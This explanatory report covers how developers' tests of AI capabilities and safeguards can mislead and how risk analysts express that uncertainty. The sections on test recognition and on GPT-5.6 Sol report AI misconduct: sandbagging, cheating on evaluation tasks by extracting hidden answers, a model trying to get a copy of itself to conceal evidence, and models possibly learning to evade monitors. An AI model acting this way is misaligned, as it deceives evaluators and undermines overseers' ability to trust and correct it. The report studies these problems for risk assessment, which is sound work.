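# Developer uncertainty about AI capabilities and safeguards in formal risk analysis

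## The decision, the two assessments and the two kinds of uncertainty

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also test the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving that help. Both kinds of test can mislead, and the company usually has to act before it has settled every doubt. In formal risk analysis, an analyst expresses those doubts as probabilities, combines them into an estimate of harm and gives it to the people who decide. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked this way, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as still in its infancy for advanced AI.

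### What a developer decides

A developer with a newly trained model can release it, restrict it to certain users or uses, delay it, or withdraw it after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September 2026, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had first released an earlier model, GPT-5.6, as a preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing during the preview.

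Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decided to pause the general release of new models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, said it did so because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for signs of abuse, fell short of what more capable models require. Johnson reports that the six-week delay applies to the release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it applies to the early training of the company's next model.

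If a developer finds only after release that the risk is unacceptable, the remedy is to withdraw the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists withdrawal alongside adding safeguards and halting deployment. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the copies. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall files that it has published.

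The developer also makes this choice more than once for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. At each stage the company evaluates both the model and the safeguards, and the model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

### The two assessments

A capability assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of what a model can do that is relevant to a given harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common methods. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. They can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or they can simulate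 a large part of an attack, give only some participants the model, and measure how much more often those participants succeed than the others. Developers usually compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards.

A safeguard assessment is a judgement of how well the measures against a harm work. These measures include training the model to refuse, classifiers, monitoring and limits on access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules on what such an assessment should contain: the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

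The decision to deploy a model depends on both judgements. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group needs both reports because whether safeguards are adequate depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, were inadequate for the models they had to guard but might have been good enough for a weaker one.

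### Risk and residual risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Touzet and colleagues apply this definition to AI. If a model can answer virology questions at expert level, the risk from that capability depends on who wants to misuse it, what obstacles they face and how much damage they could do. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which describes the steps from a model's capability to harm and gives each step a probability or quantity.

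Severity needs its own scale. The risks covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A threshold like this defines what counts as an event, which is necessary before anyone can estimate how often to expect one.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that designers can never remove all of it. In safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remainder or spend more on reducing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some AI developers' frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold, while others require a further assessment of overall risk with the safeguards in place. Where a framework only prescribes safeguards, a developer can comply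 without estimating how much risk is left. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk-management standards call for developers to assess the risk again after adding a safeguard.

### A simple formula

For harm through deliberate misuse, three quantities give a first estimate of residual risk:

**expected harmful events a year = serious attempts a year × probability that the safeguards fail × probability that the model's help makes the attempt succeed**

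The safeguard assessment gives the probability that the safeguards fail. The capability assessment helps estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds, counting only attempts that would have failed without the model. The number of attempts is estimated separately, from police work, intelligence or past usage, and the model may also change it. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, AI help with ransomware raises both the frequency of attacks and their success rate.

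Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year make a serious attempt, that the safeguards fail against 2% of them, and that the model's help turns 5% of the assisted attempts into successes. The expected number of harmful events is then 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one event in a given year is about 18%.

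If the testers were too optimistic about the safeguards and the true failure rate is 20%, the expected number of events rises tenfold, to 2 a year, and the chance of at least one in the year rises to about 87%, even though the model and the attackers are the same. If the testers had also underestimated the model's help to attackers by a factor of ten, the estimate would be 20 a year. Because the estimate is a product, errors in its factors multiply, so two moderate errors in the same direction can distort it more than one large error.

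Each factor also needs a careful definition. The probability of success has to apply to the people who get past the safeguards, who may be more skilled than the average attacker. And "the safeguards fail" has to refer to a whole attempt, in which an attacker may try many times. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 500 tries has about a 39% chance of getting through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a similar measure, in which the model succeeds against an attacker with a given number of tries only if it withholds unsafe help on every one. The same document warns that error rates on OpenAI's deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent average use. An analyst therefore cannot simply copy such a rate into the formula.

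### Chance and lack of knowledge

The three factors are uncertain in different ways, which two coins can illustrate. One coin is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias. It might land heads every time, never, or at any rate in between, and a gambler has no reason to favour one rate over another. For a single toss of either coin, the gambler should give heads a probability of one half.

Then the gambler tosses each coin ten times, and each lands heads eight times. For the fair coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half, because eight heads was luck. For the trick coin it rises to three quarters. (When every bias is equally likely at the outset, the estimate after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), here 9 ÷ 12.)

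Uncertainty about how the fair coin will land is aleatory, meaning that the analyst treats it as chance and it remains even when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty about the trick coin's bias is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and evidence can in principle reduce it. The trick coin involves both kinds, since a gambler who knows its exact bias still cannot predict the next toss. The classification depends partly on the analysis. Someone who measured the speed and spin of a toss might be able to predict it, and would then treat much of the aleatory uncertainty as epistemic.

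The two coins have the same chance of landing heads on a single toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the trick coin, because the same unknown bias affects all ten of the trick coin's tosses. Safeguards are like the trick coin. If the testers overlooked a way around them, it is open to every attacker, so failures cluster instead of being spread evenly over the years.

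Touzet and colleagues consider much of the uncertainty about AI to be epistemic. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to a model's inner workings. Developers produce a model by fitting billions of internal values to data, so they have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues expect this lack of knowledge to persist as long as developers build models this way. More testing can reduce it, but a developer who waits for it to disappear will not release anything.

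### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. For a model that has passed a test for some dangerous capability, the rule reads:

**P(capable given a pass) = P(pass given capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)**

Here P(capable) is the prior, and P(pass) is the overall probability of a pass, whether or not the model has the capability.

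Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team starts with a 30% probability that its model has the capability. The test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 10% of the models that lack it. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 would have the capability, and 60 of those would pass the test. The other 700 would lack it, and 630 of those would pass. The posterior probability that the model has the capability is therefore 60 ÷ 690, or about 9%, after a pass and 240 ÷ 310, or about 77%, after a fail.

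Suppose instead that the test detects only 40% of capable models, perhaps because the testers did too little to bring out the model's best performance. Now 180 capable models pass along with the 630 others, and the posterior after a pass is 22%. The test report would read "pass" in either case. A decision-maker who receives only that result cannot tell 9% from 22%, and also needs to know how often the test misses capable models and how likely the capability was before the test.

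Developers have met this problem in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find it, and applied stricter safeguards. Similarly, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had abilities at "Critical", a capability threshold in its rules. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet that threshold. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card about its tests of the model's conduct, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

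### From a test result to a decision

In the example with invented numbers, the model passes the more sensitive test, but the team still assigns a 9% probability to the model having the capability. If it does, its help would make half of the assisted attempts succeed, compared with 5% if it does not. With 200 attempts a year and safeguards that fail against 2% of them, the model would lead to 2 harmful events a year if it has the capability and 0.2 if it does not.

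Weighting the two rates by their probabilities gives a combined estimate of about 0.36 events a year, nearly half of which comes from the 9% chance that the test missed something. The true rate is either 0.2 or 2, so the average matches neither possibility.

Suppose the developer has decided beforehand to accept no more than 0.5 events a year. Its combined estimate is within that limit, so it releases the model. If it had relied on the less sensitive test, with its posterior of 22%, the combined estimate would have been 0.6, and the developer would have had to restrict the model, delay its release or improve the safeguards.

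Some months later, an outside team runs a different test, and the model fails it. The test has the same error rates as the sensitive one, but its errors are independent. The old posterior of 9% becomes the new prior, and Bayes' rule raises it to 43%. The estimate is now about 0.98 events a year, nearly twice the limit. The developer can withdraw the model or restrict it. The developer can also keep the model available if it halves the safeguards' failure rate to 1%, which would lower the estimate to 0.49, but the decision would then depend on how sure the developer is of the new rate.

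## How assessments of capability and of safeguards go wrong

How confident a developer can be in a measured failure rate depends on the kind of error its tests are prone to. Repeating a safeguard test that found a 1% failure rate will probably reveal whether the testers were just lucky. But if they never tried the attack that works, repeating the test will give 1% again, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. Most known errors in AI testing resemble the missed attack, in that repeating the test doesn't reveal them.

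### Too few runs, too few tasks

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its measured success rate on a test depends partly on luck. This sampling error can make the model look better or worse than it is, but it shrinks with more tries. If the true rate is 50%, 100 independent tries will usually give a result within about 10 percentage points of it, and 400 tries within about 5.

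The choice of tasks often matters more than the number of tries. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model should complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers learn almost nothing from repeating a task that the model always passes, so they need more tasks.

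In a March analysis, METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results and estimates that its effect is often a factor of two in either direction. Adding new tasks reduces this uncertainty. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. However, long tasks are expensive to prepare, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31.

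Evaluators can sometimes reach a conclusion despite a wide interval. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, at between 75 and 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low-risk improvement because the result was on trend and METR had already found that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose the risks in question.

### Too little effort to bring out the model's ability

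Capability elicitation is the attempt to get a model's best performance during testing. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools, build software around it to manage its work (scaffolding), or train it further on relevant examples (fine-tuning). They can also let it work for longer, which has the effect that is easiest to measure. Testers usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

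The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens models could use on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It defined a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual definition. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the most capable models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One exercise, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

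The gain from a larger token budget varies greatly between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the budgets that testers typically use with much larger ones on five public benchmarks. The larger budgets added about 12 percentage points on average in advanced mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with a spread of more than 10 points either way. They added little more than 1 point at most on two software benchmarks and a medical one. The software gains were small partly because testers already allow generous budgets for those benchmarks. When AISI measured from a starting budget of 1 million tokens instead, performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

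Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound, which an outsider with better tools or more computing power can exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly concludes that a capability claim describes only a test set-up unless it comes with the elicitation conditions. Testers can also overestimate capability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, which is arguably closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

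Repeating a test with the same token limit repeats the error. Raising the limit helps, but with diminishing returns. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. The developer has to stop somewhere, and the Frontier Model Forum advises matching what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, which requires an assumption about their resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one framework in which the developer promises to take attackers' resources into account but does not say what it assumes them to be, or how much computing power is used for fine-tuning.

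### Improvements after release

Users can learn to get better results from a model even if the developer never changes it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompting techniques and tools often improve rapidly after a release, so a model may be able to do things months later that it could not do at launch. More testing before release cannot measure the effect of tools that do not exist yet.

Falling token prices have a similar effect. AISI's larger budget was 20 times its smaller one, so if prices fell to a twentieth of today's, an attacker who can now afford the 2-hour performance could afford the 14-hour performance from the same model.

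This error, too, leads developers to underestimate capability. Some add a safety margin to the result, or treat it as valid only for a limited time and then test again with newer tools. Developers also test versions of the model that they have trained to refuse less, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill, because even attackers with few resources may be able to undo a model's refusals. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* considers such testing before release especially important when a developer publishes the model's files, which it cannot take back.

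### Tasks that stand in for the threat

Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure something related. Whether the result overstates or understates the danger depends on what this substitute leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarks ignore obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Testers can also miss a danger by choosing the wrong substitute. A model that fails a test of thinking up new biological threats may still help an attacker in some way that they did not test. An attacker could also combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

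METR's tasks make models look more capable than they would be at real work, because the tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring covered the overall quality of the work.

Repeating a substitute task makes the result more precise but doesn't show how closely the task matches the real threat. To measure that, testers need a more realistic exercise, such as the biology trial described below.

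### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how capable it is. METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on some cybersecurity tests partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but the results understate what they can do.

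Near the top of a test, the estimate also depends heavily on the statistics. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls with the length of the task along an S-shaped curve:

**P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours. When it changed the data so that the model had no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate dropped to 9 hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it fell more steeply and reached one half at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public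 lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over 7 hours.

A test with too low a ceiling normally understates ability, but most of the alternatives METR tried would lower its recent estimates, so it is unclear whether those estimates are too high or too low. Running the same tasks again would not settle this. METR needs longer tasks, and in February METR (2026) described even its enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

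### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently during the test. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either way, evaluators can miss a dangerous ability, or the model's behaviour can look better than it would be in use. Repeating the test does not help if the model detects it each time.

To study sandbagging, researchers have trained models to hide an ability, for example by answering like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reviews several such experiments. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. Adding random noise to a model's internal values also helped expose concealment, because an ordinary model gets worse as the noise grows, while a model that is holding back may improve. These results suggest that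 testers can often uncover sandbagging if they look for it. They do not show how often released models sandbag, because the researchers created the concealment themselves.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR did not report how often this happened, so the observation provides no basis for correcting a score.

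### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was that the model cheated. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

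METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes the model could not solve those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. This is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end corresponding to more than five years of full-time human work.

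The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the interval around 11.3 hours does not include 71 hours. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong, and more runs would not show which rule is right. Different instructions might help, since METR believes the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

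METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. But even the lowest, which counts every cheating run as a failure, is an estimated horizon of about 11 hours, so it would be unreasonable for a developer to assume that the model can handle only short tasks. The test does not provide an upper limit.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because the trend would mislead if the model departed from it and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports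 that the review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The novice biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

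The primary endpoint, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters in a separate survey had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

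A negative result from such a trial should change a developer's mind only a little. Suppose a developer thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect, and the trial would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a negative result lowers the probability that AI doubles the odds from 50% to 0.5 × 0.64 ÷ (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 40%.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But other results also suggest that AI helped. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its success rate in growing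 cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

A developer can conclude that the models of mid-2025 probably did not make the average beginner several times more likely to succeed at a single laboratory task. It cannot conclude that they gave no help, or treat 2.62 as a limit on what an attacker might gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A more skilled user might have got more help from the same models.

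The result is also dated. Participants struggled with a task that required exact genetic sequences, partly because the models often got the sequences wrong. Hong and colleagues report that specialised biology tools have since significantly reduced such errors. A larger trial with the same models would narrow the interval, but a developer releasing a model in late 2026 would still have to judge how much more help the new model gives.

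In the trial, models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the work. A developer that relied on the benchmarks alone would probably have overestimated how much the models helped beginners in mid-2025.

### Attacks that the testers did not try

Testers can measure a safeguard's failure rate only against attacks they know of or can invent, and people trying to defeat the safeguard may find others. Missing those attacks makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. The size of this error is hard to measure because test results don't cover attacks that nobody tried, and the error becomes visible only when someone else finds one.

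Suppose testers accurately measure that a safeguard fails against 1% of attempts that use familiar attacks, but they overlook an attack against which it fails 60% of the time. If one attempt in ten uses the overlooked attack, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, almost seven times the measured rate. With the 200 attempts a year and the 5% chance of success from the earlier example, the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.1 a year to about 0.7. New testers with different ideas would have a better chance of finding the overlooked attack than the same testers running ten thousand more tests with familiar attacks, which would only confirm the 1% rate.

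### Attackers who adapt

The share of attackers who use the overlooked attack can grow beyond one in ten, because attackers can drop what fails, repeat what works and tell each other about it. If half of them come to use it, the failure rate in the example rises to 30.5% and the expected number of events to about 3 a year, even though the safeguard has not changed. Repeated tests with a fixed list of attacks cannot capture this, because the failure rate depends on how attackers respond to the safeguard.

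Adaptation also undermines the assumption that tries are independent, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try than one who starts afresh. An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues suggests how much feedback can help, although it used exam questions and not attacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets raised scores by 15.5 percentage points when models learned after each submission whether it was correct, and by 8.3 points when they did not.

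Some safeguards, such as monitoring for misconduct, have to work against the model itself, and training can teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving better. GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, and OpenAI detected it and reported it to METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. In one of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. In METR's view, an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether a model has improved or only become better at evading monitors, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

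### Differences between the tested and the deployed system

A safeguard test applies to a particular combination of model, classifiers and settings. The developer may later relax a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, or offer the model in a product with different tools. The measured failure rate may then be too high or too low for the new combination, and repeating the test on the old one will not show which.

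A model can also change after it is tested. Some developers test a version from shortly before the end of training and then check automatically that later changes stay within set limits. The Frontier Model Forum considers these checks not yet reliable. Differences between versions can be important. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

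Testers sometimes remove safeguards deliberately, which helps separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers in their biology trial, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions. Treating the trial's result as the risk from a protected model would ignore the effect of the classifiers. The opposite mistake is to measure capability on a model that refuses many of the questions, then multiply the result by the probability that the safeguards fail. This counts the refusals twice and underestimates the risk.

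If a developer publishes the model's files, users can change the configuration themselves, so a test of the safeguards that came with the files covers only users who leave those safeguards in place.

### Which errors average out

In the table, an error "averages out" if more data of the same kind would shrink it.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the assessment | Measured size or illustration | Does it average out? |
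|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual runs | Either direction | About ±10 points with 100 tries, ±5 with 400, at a true rate of 50% | Yes, with more runs |
| Choice of tasks | Either direction | METR: often a factor of two each way | Yes, with more tasks of the same kind |
| Few participants in a trial | Either direction | Hong and colleagues: ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 | Yes, with more participants |
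| Weak elicitation | Capability looks too low | AISI: 2 hours or 14, depending on the token limit | No |
| Improvements after release | Capability looks too low | The same gap, if tokens became 20 times cheaper | No |
| Substitute tasks | Either direction | Hong and colleagues: 5.2% against 6.6%, despite strong benchmark scores | No |
| Saturated tests | Either direction | METR: up to 35% lower with other curves | No |
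| Cheating on the test | Either direction, depending on the scoring | METR: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No |
| Recognising the test or underperforming | Capability looks too low, conduct too good | METR observed awareness but gave no rate | No |
| Untried attacks | Safeguards look too strong | Illustration: 6.9% instead of 1% | No |
| Adaptive attackers | Safeguards look too strong | Illustration: 30.5% instead of 1% | No |
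| Different configuration in use | Either direction | McFadyen and colleagues: the newer of two versions was the first model to complete both simulated attacks | No |

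## Ways of stating uncertainty about a risk

Most errors in AI testing do not average out, so a developer that reports a safeguard's failure rate also has to state how wrong the rate could be. Risk analysts have several ways of doing this, and the more informative ones require more evidence or more judgement.

To compare them, suppose testers make 200 attempts to get past a safeguard, choosing attacks at random in the proportions they expect from real attackers. Four attempts succeed, all of them among the 20 that used one particular attack. (These numbers are invented, as are all later figures for this safeguard.)

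### Words, single numbers and ranges

The developer could rate the chance of failure as "low". One reader may take this to mean 1 in 10 and another may take it to mean 1 in 10,000, and no later record of failures could clearly prove the rating wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about predictions that use words such as "significantly". If an analyst instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and it doesn't occur, reviewers know to re-examine the analysis.

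Some organisations define words such as "low" on a scale. The UK's National Risk Register places each threat on a grid of likelihood and impact categories, an approach that Touzet and colleagues call semi-quantitative. This makes "low" less ambiguous, but failure rates of 2% and 4% could still fall in the same category.

A best estimate is more specific. Four failures in 200 attempts give an estimate of 2%, which an analyst can use directly in the formula for expected harmful events. But a reader who sees only "2%" cannot tell whether it comes from 200 attempts or 20,000, or whether one attack caused every failure. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

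The developer could report a worst case instead. The literal worst case is a failure rate of 100%, which is no use for comparing safeguards, so the developer could use a "reasonable worst case", as emergency planners often do. In a workshop, a British committee on modelling how pollutants spread through the air found that the government's emergency science advisers expected to develop one (ADMLC, 2014). For the invented safeguard, the developer might assume that every attacker uses the attack that worked, which gives a failure rate of 4 out of 20, or 20%.

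Readers cannot tell from that figure how likely the worst case is. Combining worst-case assumptions also multiplies their effects. In the earlier formula, a 2% failure rate gave 0.2 harmful events a year. If the developer assumes a 20% failure rate, twice as many attempts and ten times the chance of success, it gets 40 events a year, but all three assumptions may be far less likely to hold together than any one of them alone.

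A developer can report an interval, which gives a low and a high value for the failure rate. For four failures in 200 attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The reader can see that the estimate is rough, but not whether 1% is more likely than 4%.

Intervals can also become very wide when an analyst carries them through a calculation. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calculated the concentration of ammonia 300 metres downwind of a leaking tank, using intervals for the wind speed, the size of the hole and a flow coefficient. Across four weather classes, the result ranged from 698 to 306,632 milligrams per cubic metre, a ratio of about 440. When he replaced the intervals with probability distributions, he could also find, for each weather class, the concentration with only a 5% chance of being exceeded. A regulator can base a rule on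 such a figure and choose how cautious the rule should be.

### Confidence bounds and credible intervals

Two schools of statistics produce intervals that look alike but have different meanings.

Frequentist statistics treats the true failure rate as fixed and only the test results as random. If a safeguard fails in four of 200 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 4.5%, because a true rate of 4.5% would produce four or fewer failures in only about 5% of such tests. The 95% means that, over many tests, this method would give a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this safeguard's failure rate is below 4.5%.

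A Bayesian analyst uses the test results to update her prior and reports a credible interval, which contains the true failure rate with a stated probability. If she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, her 95% upper credible bound is also about 4.5%.

The two bounds differ when she has other evidence. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts got past an earlier, similar safeguard, and she considers those attempts just as relevant. She now has 14 failures in 300 attempts, and her bound rises to about 7%, while a confidence bound calculated from the new test alone stays at 4.5%.

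Readers of AI risk reports often have to work out whether an interval is a confidence interval or a credible interval. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a "confidence interval", then turn the answers into probability distributions and draw thousands of random values from them. Used this way, the ranges express the experts' degrees of belief, so they are effectively credible intervals. In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues reported an 86% probability that AI has a positive effect. This is a Bayesian statement, because frequentists do not assign probabilities to a fixed effect.

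Both versions of the 4.5% bound assume that real attackers will choose attacks in the same proportions as the testers did. If they all used the attack that worked, the failure rate would be 20%, far above the bound. A Bayesian can account for this possibility by assigning it a probability.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The best-known framework for doing so comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole list:

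**R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}**

Here *s*ᵢ is a scenario, *p*ᵢ its probability and *x*ᵢ the damage it would cause. For example, *s*ᵢ might be that a criminal gets past a model's safeguards and uses the model to help shut down a hospital's computers. Then *p*ᵢ would be the probability of this happening in the coming year, and *x*ᵢ an estimate of the damage.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor accident as equal. One chance in 1,000 of killing 1,000 people has the same product as the certainty of killing one. They prefer to keep the whole list of scenarios, with their probabilities and consequences, and draw it as a risk curve, which shows the probability of damage at or above each level.

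No list of scenarios is complete, as critics of nuclear risk studies had stressed. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding an "other" category for everything the analysts have not thought of and giving it a probability too. They point out that analysts always have some evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence is stronger for a type of reactor that has operated for decades than for an AI model released last month.

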